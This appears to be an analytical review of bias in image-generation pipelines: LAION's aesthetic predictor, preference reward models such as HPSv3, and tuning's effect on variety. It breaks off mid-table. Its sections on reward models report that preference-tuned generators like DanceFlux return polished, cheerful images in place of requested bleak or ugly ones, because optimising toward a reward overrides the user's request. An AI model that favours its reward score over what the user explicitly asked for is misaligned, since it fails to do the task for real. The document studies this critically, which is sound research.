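Suppose that entries in a contest about fear average 5.0 and entries in a skyscape contest average 5.8. An excellent photograph of fear that beats its contest's average by 0.7 gets 5.7, slightly less than an average skyscape. A predictor trained on these raw scores learns to rate pictures of fear lower than skyscapes, even though voters were never asked to compare the two. It can learn this easily because CLIP embeddings represent the subject of a picture very well. Subtracting each contest's average before training would have removed the problem.

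The numbers in this example are invented, but Murray and colleagues found that photos in contests with negative themes, such as fear, tend to get lower scores. A filter built on these scores may therefore remove gloomy pictures partly because of how the contests worked.

Averaging the votes causes another distortion. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and the other half give it 3, it averages 6, the same as one that everyone gives 6. A photograph gets a very high average only if hardly anyone dislikes it. Murray and colleagues found that the photographs with the most divided votes tended to be unconventional, for example in their technique. They published the full spread of votes for each photograph so that others could study this disagreement, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages.

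### What scores highly

Taylor and colleagues also audited the predictor's scores on three collections: the 1.2 billion LAION images that scored at least 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They mainly compared images that scored above 6.5 with those that scored below it.

The 25 most common source websites supplied 36% of all the LAION images and 52% of those with an aesthetic score of at least 6.5. Online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts dominated the full set. Sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, were more prominent among the high-scoring images.

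They then compared the captions, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word | score ≥ 6.5) / P(word)]

A word's association value is above zero if the word is more common in the captions of high-scoring images than in the whole set, and below zero if it is rarer. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of the identity terms tested and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people were rarer in these captions than chance would predict. "Gay" appeared in 102 of them, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none.

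Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were over-represented, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were under-represented. Captions mentioning Asian or African people were selected at higher rates than those mentioning Latino, Caucasian or European people. Taylor and colleagues caution that people often leave whiteness unstated, so captions are a poor guide to how many white people the pictures show. "White" is also a colour word, which makes its count even harder to interpret.

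Only 177 of the 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. No image qualified from the museum's Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman departments, or from the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Chance can't explain this, because at the museum's overall rate about 21 of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images would have passed.

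Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white western taste. The medium of the works probably explains much of it, as they partly acknowledge. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts passed. That department's median score was 4.72, almost identical to the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects wherever the objects come from. Even so, the filtered set leaves a generator with few images from many cultures, because most of the museum's images from those cultures are of objects.

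WikiArt allows a fairer comparison, because it consists of visual art by mostly western artists and sorts the works by genre.

| Genre | Works | Scoring 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 693 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Nude | 1,923 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |

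The differences between artists are even larger. Édouard Cortès painted Paris streets, and 208 of his 214 works scored at least 6.5. So did 168 of the 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, a similar painter. Only 1 of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Warhol's 107 or Dalí's 479 did.

The low score for nudes is a problem for another of Taylor and colleagues' interpretations. They connect the results for captions about women with the "male gaze" of western art, in which women appear for men to look at. If the predictor simply gave high scores to images of that kind, painted nudes would probably do well. The caption results still show a real imbalance in the dataset, but it could have more to do with the kinds of photographs people caption with the word "woman".

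### How strong the selection is

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of WikiArt but 73% of the works that score at least 6.5. Dividing the odds after filtering by the odds before it shows how much more often these genres pass than the rest:

(0.73 / 0.27) ÷ (0.39 / 0.61) ≈ 4.2

Of the 32,072 cityscapes, portraits and landscapes, 1,737 (5.4%) pass the filter, compared with about 1.3% of all other works. If a generator trained on the works that passed and reproduced their proportions perfectly, nearly three-quarters of its paintings would belong to these three genres, even though nobody had asked for more of them.

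Paintings by Cortès and Blanchard inflate this figure. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, they account for 376 of the 539 cityscapes that pass. Without them, the pass rate for cityscapes would drop from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The apparent preference for cityscapes would be mostly a preference for these two painters' glowing Paris streets. The three genres together would still pass about 3.3 times as often as the rest.

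The threshold is a more serious limitation, because Stable Diffusion's developers filtered at 4.5 or 5, which is much less selective. The median score was 5.51 for Picasso's works and 5.17 for Dalí's, so most of their works would have passed either threshold. Abstract paintings had a median of 4.94, so a threshold of 5 removes more than half of them and a threshold of 4.5 removes less than half. As a hypothetical example, if a mild filter kept 95% of the three favoured genres and 75% of the rest, the favoured genres' share would rise from 39% to only about 45%.

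Images of museum objects scored lower. In 15 of the Metropolitan Museum's 19 departments, the median score was below 5, so the threshold of 5 used for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have removed most of their images. Even a threshold of 4.5 would have removed most images from the Greek and Roman and the ancient West Asian departments.

### Is it a taste for photorealism?

The works that the predictor scores highly are better described as recognisable scenes, attractively composed and without much distortion, than as photorealistic. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". Most of its training images are photographs, and it gives higher scores to realist painting than to cubism or pop art. But Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score (5.89) than Realist ones (5.87), and a high-scoring Hokusai print looks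 little like a photograph.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) offers some support for the photorealism reading. Xu took 210 real photographs of faces and lightened or darkened only the skin in small steps. The LAION predictor's scores were highest near the original and fell in both directions. Making the same change to everything except the skin lowered scores by a similar amount, so the effect was not specific to skin. Xu concludes that the predictor rewards fidelity. However, changing the brightness of one part of a photograph can make it look badly edited, and the predictor could penalize bad editing without scoring photographs higher than paintings.

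Xu also found that the predictor appeared to strongly favour darker skin in faces generated by SDXL. On the real photographs, the effect was reversed and 6.5 times smaller. Tests on AI-generated pictures may therefore misrepresent how an aesthetic predictor filters real ones.

There is also some direct evidence against the view that the filter selects for photorealism. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compared aesthetic predictors on a set of images designed to reflect a realistic mix and rated by trained professionals. It reports that LAION's predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots, and attributes this to training data from AI-art communities. Such data made up about a third of the total, so it can only be part of the explanation, and ERNIE-Image's developers were promoting a rival predictor of their own. Still, high scores for both anime and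 snapshots do not fit neatly with a preference for either photorealism or polish.

### Does the filter change what a generator makes?

The audit covers only the filter. It does not compare a generator trained on filtered images with one trained on unfiltered images, so it cannot show how much of any model's default style comes from the filter. Prompts, later tuning and guidance could strengthen the filter's effect or hide it.

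*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) comes closest to such a comparison. The researchers trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design twice, once on a raw collection of a billion images and once on a filtered quarter of it. Filtering raised the average aesthetic score of the training data from 5.00 to 5.33, and the average score of the generated pictures rose from 5.07 to 5.20, about 40% as much. The increase may have been smaller partly because the test prompts specified what to draw, which left the model less room to change the mix of subjects.

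This is decent evidence that filtered training data leads to higher-scoring pictures, but it does not isolate the effect of the aesthetic filter, because the researchers also removed duplicates, small images and sexual content. Both results are predicted scores, so they do not show that people would have found the pictures more attractive, or that the pictures had softer light or smoother skin.

In *LACON*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how strict a filter should be by training copies of one generator on between 5% and 100% of a collection of 110 million images. To keep fewer images, they raised the minimum aesthetic score together with the requirements for sharpness, visual detail and freedom from watermarks. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, the generator's score rose slightly from 67.0 with all the images to 68.0 with 65% of them, but fell sharply to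 58.3 with 5%.

The best filtered model did noticeably worse on pictures of some unusual subjects, such as morpho butterflies and mineral terraces, than a model trained on the whole collection with the quality scores supplied as labels. Users of the labelled model can turn the aesthetic score up or down. The labelled model also scored up to 71.6 on GenEval, higher than every filtered model. This suggests that removing images is unnecessary for good results, though a high default score could bring back the same look.

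Other experiments show that filters can remove things their designers did not mean to remove. *Alchemist* (2025) found that very strict aesthetic and technical thresholds skewed the content of a fine-tuning set and made models follow prompts less well. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that used no aesthetic score but removed images for faults such as being too small, dark, bright, saturated or plain. A model trained on the filtered images scored 0.12 for rendering text, down from 0.52, presumably because pictures full of writing had failed the test more often. The team dropped the filter and decided to describe flaws such as watermarks in the captions instead.

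A filter can also change who appears in the output. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that after the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data, its models sometimes generated more men and fewer women. The filter had no rule about gender, and OpenAI developed a correction. The LAION predictor's skew towards captions about women could in principle shift a generator's output in the opposite direction.

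Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.1 with 1.2 would not isolate the effect of filtering by aesthetic score. Anyone can download both models, and only 1.2 was trained on images chosen by score, but it also had 515,000 more steps of training, and its images had to pass a watermark check. A fair comparison would train two copies of 1.1 for the same number of extra steps, one on images scoring above 5 and the other on a random sample of equal size that met the same watermark and resolution limits. Researchers could then generate several hundred pictures from each for prompts like "a photo of flowers" and compare their light, colour, sharpness and mood without using an aesthetic score.

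### What developers disclose

It has become harder to find out which filters a model's developers used. Stability AI published exact thresholds for Stable Diffusion 2, but Taylor and colleagues note that the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) mentions only "filtered publicly available data". They suggest that lawsuits and public scrutiny may have made developers more cautious. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was undisclosed, although the documentation mentioned aesthetic ranking.

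Some developers still outline their filtering methods. *HiDream-I1* (2025) names a LAION model as its aesthetic filter and reports discarding images below "a specified aesthetic score threshold", but doesn't give the number. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a filter against "poor visual appeal" that was also meant to preserve a range of styles, and it gives no number either. Liang and colleagues report that the HunyuanImage developers discarded more than 55% of their raw images and applied the same aesthetic thresholds to every kind of content. Krea, by contrast, deliberately limited aesthetic filtering when it trained Krea 2.

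Missing thresholds matter because a cutoff of 4.5 on LAION's scale keeps half the images, while a cutoff of 6.5 keeps almost none. Taylor and colleagues could audit LAION's predictor because anyone can download it and run it on a museum's collection. If a company keeps its own predictor private, outsiders can study only the finished generator, where the filter's effects are mixed with those of every later stage of training.

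## What do reward models favour, and can that override the user's request?

An aesthetic predictor influences which pictures a generator is trained on. Developers use reward models later, when they tune the generator. Unlike LAION's predictor, reward models usually score a picture together with its prompt, so they could give a blurred, gloomy photograph a high score when the user asks for one. Some mostly do, but others, including the recent HPSv3, tend to give a higher score to a prettier picture that doesn't match the request.

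### How choices between pictures become scores

Developers often fit reward models, as Krea did, with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the gap between two pictures' scores matters. If the model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is

1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 1)) ≈ 0.73

Training then compares this prediction with the actual choice, using the loss

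log(1 + e^(score of loser − score of winner))

The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training widens the gap a little after a vote for A and narrows it 2.7 times as strongly after a vote for B, because B was less likely under the model's scores. Over many votes, the gap settles at the size that matches the vote shares, which is 0.85 if 70% of people choose A and 2.94 if 95% do. The supplement to *HPSv3* (2025) shows that several well-known reward models use this same loss, although the formulas in their papers look different.

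Adding 5 to the score of every picture for one prompt would not change any of these predictions. Training therefore doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare, which matters when people compare the scores of famous paintings with those of AI pictures.

A reward model also has to fit everything people care about into one number. Suppose the score adds points for matching the prompt to points for looking good, and the prompt asks for a blurred, badly lit street. A faithful picture might get 3 points for the match and 1 for its looks, while a glossy one gets 1 and 4, so the glossy picture scores higher, 5 to 4. The same model could rank ordinary pairs sensibly, because when the prompt doesn't ask for blur, the better-looking picture usually matches it just as well.

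### Whose choices, and about what

How much the prompt counts in a reward model's score depends partly on the instructions people followed when they compared pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) and *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describe how these instructions differed.

| Reward model | Who compared the pictures | What the instructions emphasised |
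|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Anonymous users of a web app | The picture they personally preferred |
| ImageReward | Annotators | Match to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness |
| HPSv2 | Annotators | Match to the prompt and image quality, with quality taking precedence |
| HPSv3 | Annotators who passed an entry test | Overall preference, including detail, artistry and aesthetics |

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had the strictest selection of annotators. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of pictures. Would-be annotators then had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from this set. Someone who agreed with the artists on 90% of pairs would pass about 96% of the time, but someone who agreed on 70% would pass only about 24%. The test therefore excludes careless people, but also many careful people with different tastes.

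Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs for which confidence in the result exceeded 95%. Confidence is not the same as the share of votes, since one pair in the supplement reached 98% with eight of nine annotators agreeing. The filter is reasonable because disagreement often comes from careless clicks or equally good pictures, and a model learns little from such pairs.

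But people also disagree because they like different things. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose a sunny street over a bleak one. If the pair stayed in the data, the model would learn a modest gap of 0.85 between the two. If the filter removes the pair, the model has to extrapolate from others, perhaps ones in which almost everyone preferred a clean, sharp picture to a botched one. Guo and colleagues argue that unconventional tastes would show up in exactly these disagreements. In the photography contests behind LAION's predictor, the photographs with the most divided votes tended to be unconventional, which supports their argument.

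Guo and colleagues overstate the filter's use, though, when they write that HPSv3 was trained only on pairs above the 95% mark. According to the supplement, about 620,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic (the dataset behind PickScore), ImageReward's dataset and the choices of Midjourney users, and these pairs did not have to pass the filter.

The annotators' instructions may matter as much as the filter. Annotators were told to weigh several aspects of a picture and warned, "do not only consider the text and image correlation". This is reasonable for ordinary prompts, but it gives annotators little reason to choose an ugly picture when one was requested. Nearly 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40, which the supplement presents as an advantage for capturing the tastes of "fashion-conscious consumers".

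Ma and colleagues also added 57,759 real photographs as the reward model's examples of the top of the quality range. They chose the top 10% in each category according to another scoring model, an aesthetic predictor that they had retrained because an open-source one strongly favoured oil paintings. A successor, *HPSv3++*, also accounts for how capable the generator is and how far its tuning has gone, but the published tests of anti-aesthetic requests used HPSv3.

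### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people confuse an attractive face with a good picture. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some ranked the pictures by image fidelity and others by aesthetic preference. All then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

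The researchers analysed only the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated pictures could not affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging fidelity (p = .0018) or aesthetics (p = .0006), and the tendency was stronger for aesthetics (p = .028). However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

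This could affect public leaderboards, which rank image models by letting visitors choose between two pictures. These leaderboards often use Elo ratings, a chess system that is essentially the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a contest between the less attractive real faces and the more attractive AI faces. The AI faces finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52%.

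These simulations used hand-picked match-ups, so they show that a leaderboard could be skewed, not that any existing one is. The attractiveness gap was also larger in the first contest, where the AI faces led by 34 points, than in the other, where the real faces led by 10.

To see whether reward models have the same bias, the team edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, then correlated the strength of each edit with the models' scores. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and another reward model, MPS (0.49). For ImageReward its correlation was 0.30, and narrow eyes and two other attributes had stronger ones. Neither LAION's predictor nor CLIP showed this pattern. ImageReward's instructions put the least emphasis on taste, which may explain its weaker bias.

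The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, and the effect was smaller in unedited images. On real photographs, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores was 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. On faces that five generators produced from prompts that did not mention attractiveness, the correlations for the four most affected reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35.

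Even a modest correlation can matter, because optimisation can magnify it. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, a method that repeatedly adjusts the starting noise, but not the generator's weights, to raise a reward model's score. They gave the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" to both the generator and the reward model, HPSv2.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a separate model's average estimate of attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for faces generated by PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 for those generated by SDXL-Turbo. The separate model classified only 81% of test faces correctly, but errors of that kind are unlikely to explain such a large shift.

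HPSv2.1's scores rose at the same time, so by its measure the pictures were better answers to the prompt. The team reduced the problem by subtracting an amount that depended on each face's estimated attractiveness. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation with HPSv3's scores from 0.33 to 0.09.

### Race, gender and sexualised pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO, with three fast generators, to find out what else changes as a score rises. When they optimised for PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a cellphone.

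For race, they searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then optimised the noise and classified the person's race again. Of the pictures not initially classified as White, 89% were classified as White after optimisation for HPSv2, 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP.

Some of this may be a return to the generators' defaults, because the researchers deliberately started from noise that gave unusual results. But the reward models do seem to determine the direction of the change, because people in the pictures kept their original classification more often when the team lowered the scores instead of raising them. The race classifier was built on CLIP, so the results for optimising CLIP are the hardest to interpret.

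The researchers also used reward models to score existing pictures, in matched sets that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even for prompts such as "dishonest". Women scored higher in occupations where more women work. The matched images sometimes differed in earrings or backgrounds too. Average ranks show how consistent a difference is, but not how large.

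Optimising images for different reward models can shift the gender of the people in them in opposite directions. When Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 faces for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men. Human preference is therefore a poor explanation of any single result, because different sets of human choices produced opposite tendencies.

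### Can reward models recognise a requested ugly picture?

These experiments mostly concern faces. Guo and colleagues tested a much wider range of requests, starting from 300 ordinary photo captions. For each, they chose two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, and had Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, rewrite the caption to ask for a bad version of each quality. In an example from the dataset *aas benchmark 2*, the model added "clashing, overexposed, and muddy colors" and a mood that "feels dark, random, and unfinished" to a caption about a woman smiling on the phone. It is hard to make a picture both overexposed and dark, and few artists would phrase a request this way, so the prompts are best treated as a stress test.

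Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the anti-aesthetic prompt. The researchers used Qwen3-VL to judge which picture better matched the anti-aesthetic prompt, and removed ties. They then gave that prompt and both pictures to a range of scorers.

| Scorer | Type | Picked the better match |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | Matches images with text | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | Matches images with text | 91.3% |
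| GPT-5-Chat | General-purpose AI model | 85.3% |
| PickScore | Reward model | 85.1% |
| HPS | Reward model | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 76.2% |
| MPS | Reward model | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Reward model | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 38.1% |

A model that couldn't understand the prompts would be right about half the time. HPSv3 did worse, so it must have systematically favoured the wrong picture. In one pair, it gave 14.56 to the picture that ignored the request and 11.89 to the one that followed it. Under the simple Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that 94% of people would choose the wrong picture. BLIP and CLIP did well, even though they are older and smaller than HPSv3's underlying model. Developers built several of the reward models on top of them, so their results suggest that the prompts were not too complicated for the reward models, and that preference training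 caused the failures.

PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat at this task, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that reward models "perform very poorly" is too sweeping. The HPS series, however, got worse with each version tested, even though its makers developed it to predict human preferences better. A reward model can improve at predicting what people usually choose while getting worse at recognising exceptions.

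The test is also unbalanced. The published figures for CLIP imply that the anti-aesthetic picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a scorer that always chose that picture would have done very well without using the prompt. The test can therefore detect a bias towards polished pictures, but not a bias against them.

### Negative emotions, photographs and paintings

A conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) reports a similar test with emotions. The researchers edited faces to show anger, fear or sadness, and tested whether scorers could identify the picture that matched a prompt for that emotion.

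| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 chose the happy face 81% of the time when the prompt asked for anger. For one face, its scores were 14.6 for the happy version, 12.8 for the sad one, 11.4 for the angry one and 10.6 for the frightened one. Fear was also the hardest emotion for BLIP to recognise, so some of the errors on fear may come from unclear edits. Unclear edits can't explain the results for anger, which BLIP almost always recognised.

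Guo and colleagues also scored real art. On HPSv3, Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, whereas highly rated AI pictures typically get 10 to 15. About 10,000 artworks from the LAPIS research collection scored significantly lower than AI-generated images, and on some reward models they scored below pictures from early generators such as DALL-E mini. The researchers also collected 2,928 real photographs. Their project page, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), has a leaderboard where professional photographs that deliberately break with conventional beauty rank below many AI models.

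This is weaker evidence than the paired tests. Reward models learn from comparisons between pictures for the same prompt, so a score of 5 for Munch's *The Scream* and 12 for an AI picture of a cat are not strictly on the same scale. HPSv3 was also trained mostly on photographs and AI pictures. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that it does harm whatever its cause, because low scores steer generators away from these styles. That would happen if a developer used HPSv3 to tune a generator on prompts for expressionist paintings and HPSv3 gave low scores to the more expressionist results, but its low score for *The Scream* does not establish that it would.

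### Do tuned generators ignore the request?

Guo and colleagues then compared generators with versions tuned towards human preferences. The table gives each generator's average HPSv3 score for pictures made from the ordinary captions and from the anti-aesthetic prompts. HPSv3 scored both sets against the ordinary captions, and it favours polished pictures, so a generator that followed the anti-aesthetic prompts should score much lower with those prompts than with the ordinary captions.

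| Generator | Ordinary caption | Anti-aesthetic prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| PrefFlux (tuned Flux) | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| DanceFlux (tuned Flux) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea (tuned Flux) | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground (paired with SDXL) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| SD3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| SD3.5 tuned to follow instructions | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
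| SD3.5 tuned with PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux, a version of Flux tuned by reinforcement learning, was the worst at following anti-aesthetic prompts. In about 64% of cases, Qwen3-VL judged that its anti-aesthetic picture matched the request no better than its ordinary picture. Its pictures from the anti-aesthetic prompts scored higher on average than Flux Dev's pictures from ordinary captions. When the prompts asked for negative emotions, it often returned neutral or happy faces. The poster also compares DanceFlux with Flux Krea on prompts for social criticism, such as a soldier kneeling under a blood-red sky. It reports that DanceFlux smoothed the criticism away and that HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher in all 20 of the pairs counted.

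Most of the comparisons between a base model and its tuned version were highly significant, but the effect of tuning varied. When asked for anti-aesthetic pictures, SD3.5 tuned with PickScore reduced the attractiveness of its pictures only about half as much as the base model did, yet its success rate was not significantly lower. An anti-aesthetic picture counted as a success if it matched the request even slightly better than the ordinary one. The tuned model therefore seems to have followed the requests, but to a lesser degree, even though PickScore itself scored the better match higher 85% of the time.

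The results for Playground are mixed. Its anti-aesthetic pictures scored higher than SDXL's, which suggests it followed the request less closely, but its ordinary pictures also scored higher, and the drop between the two was slightly larger than SDXL's. Guo and colleagues suggest that SDXL's score had less room to fall because its ordinary pictures were already poor. Flux Krea followed the requests better than Flux Dev, despite being tuned towards attractive pictures, though it had started from a rawer version of Flux. Preference tuning can make a generator less responsive to requests for ugliness, but does not always do so.

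Nano Banana is the clearest counterexample. Its ordinary pictures scored 12.1, about the same as Flux Dev's, but its anti-aesthetic pictures averaged only 2.7. Google has not explained what it did differently, and the comparison includes no base model for Nano Banana, so its success could come from better language understanding, different tuning or both.

### How far to trust the AI judge

Qwen3-VL wrote the anti-aesthetic prompts and also judged which pictures matched them, so one model's quirks could affect both steps. Guo and colleagues compared its judgements with people's and found good agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5-Chat agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85.3% of pairs. That figure is probably a little low because the researchers counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the ordinary picture.

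This is enough to support the main result. If Qwen3-VL were wrong in every case where GPT-5-Chat disagreed with it, and HPSv3 were right in all of those cases, HPSv3's accuracy would still rise only from 38% to 53%, barely better than guessing. But the same margin of error is far too large to determine whether PickScore is better than HPS, or whether either is worse than GPT-5-Chat.

Vision-language models would be less trustworthy judges of beauty. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 of them to assess 31,220 images that 438 people had already rated. The models judged technical quality, overall appeal and the emotion a picture evokes. When the prompt included no information about the viewer, 17 of the 19 gave answers closer to women's ratings than to men's on all three tasks. On overall appeal, 17 were also closest to the ratings of people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to those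 of people with a university education.

The measure identifies only the closest group, however narrow the margin, so 17 out of 19 shows a consistent tendency but not necessarily a large one. When Li and colleagues put the viewer's gender, age or education into the prompt, the result for emotions reversed, with 17 models closer to men. Similarity to women's answers fell by 0.38 for Gemini 2.0 Flash but barely changed for several open models. The study covers models from 2023 to early 2025 and leaves out culture, race and religion, so we can't tell from it whose taste current judges are closest to.

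Qwen3-VL had an easier task in Guo and colleagues' experiment, because whether a picture is blurred and badly lit is much less a matter of taste than whether it is beautiful. A judge that mildly favours polished images could still correctly identify the blurrier picture. BLIP, which has no preference training, also agreed with Qwen3-VL 96.5% of the time.

### Is it wrong for a default to please most people?

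One defence of aesthetic tuning is that most people like clear, attractive pictures, so making them the default is good design. On this view, the anti-aesthetic prompts mostly ask for technical faults, and developers shouldn't give many users a worse experience to satisfy the few who want muddy colours.

Guo and colleagues reply that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could count as a technical fault, and that photographers even use blur to suggest movement or emotion. They compare an image generator to photo-editing software, which would seem absurd if it wouldn't blur a picture when asked. They also deny that there is a trade-off, since Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can make both conventional and unconventional pictures well.

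*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* adds the historical argument that people at first rejected Impressionism, Cubism and the Bauhaus because they didn't fit the taste of the time. This is a good reason to keep unpopular styles possible, but a much weaker reason to make them the default, since people have also rejected a great deal of art that nobody later came to admire.

Another defence is that aesthetic tuning keeps users safe. Guo and colleagues distinguish pictures that harm or target people from those that are merely sad, grotesque or critical, and argue that suppressing the second kind protects companies' reputations. The distinction is sound, but their experiments don't show why developers tune models this way. DanceFlux's cheerful faces could easily be a by-product of tuning for a higher reward score.

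They also worry that, over the longer term, a single score can replace the richer values it was meant to measure, much as a step count can replace an interest in health. They call this "value capture", a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. They suggest that users may in turn adapt their tastes to what the models return, which they call "reversed alignment". Both effects are plausible, but the experiments tested only models and did not measure changes in what people want.

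Guo and colleagues accept that a system "may reasonably prioritize general preferences by default", as long as users can override it, which narrows the disagreement about defaults. Popular taste is decent evidence of what someone wants when they ask only for "a photo of flowers", but much poorer evidence when they ask for wilted flowers in harsh light. Relying on popular taste is therefore justified for filling gaps in a request, but not for replacing choices the user has already made.

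Developers still have to decide how literally to take a request. Someone who asks for "a bad photo of my dinner" may want a funny snapshot with convincing flash glare rather than the worst picture the model can make. Making an unattractive picture well is a way of interpreting this request, but returning a magazine photograph ignores it.

The polish of a model's ordinary pictures is a poor guide to how much of it will remain when the prompt asks for something else. Flux Dev, Flux Krea and Nano Banana make about equally polished pictures from ordinary captions, with average scores of 12.1 or 12.2, but with the anti-aesthetic prompts their averages fall to 9.1, 7.7 and 2.7 respectively. DanceFlux's default hardly changes with these prompts, so it is the best example here of a persistent default.

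Even if a generator follows the request, however, the user may not see the result. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to choose among finished pictures. If a product made several pictures from a prompt for a bleak, blurred street and showed only the one with the highest HPSv3 score, the user could easily receive the prettiest and least faithful one, even though the generator had also made exactly what the user asked for.

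## Why does tuning to human preferences reduce variety?

A generator tuned on a reward model's scores may end up making almost nothing but glossy pictures, even if the reward model scores them only slightly higher than plain ones. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the many kinds of picture that would fit the prompt. Much of it follows from the tuning objective, which turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often each kind of picture appears.

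### What ideal tuning would produce

Tuning usually has two aims. The generator should earn high rewards, and it should stay close to the reference model, its copy from before tuning. For a given prompt, the goal is to maximise

average of r(x) − β · average of log(p(x) / p_ref(x))

Here r(x) is the reward for picture x, p(x) is the tuned model's probability of producing it, and p_ref(x) is the reference model's. Both averages are over pictures the tuned model produces. The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β is the strength of the penalty.

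To find the best p, imagine moving a little probability from one picture to another. The move helps if r(x) − β·log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) is higher for the picture that gains probability. When no move helps any more, this quantity must be the same for every picture, and rearranging gives

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

After tuning, an image's probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. The result is much older than image generators. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists reached it in the 2000s, and researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

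Suppose a base model given the prompt "a photo of flowers" produces snapshots 60% of the time, garden scenes 30% and studio bouquets 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Style | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
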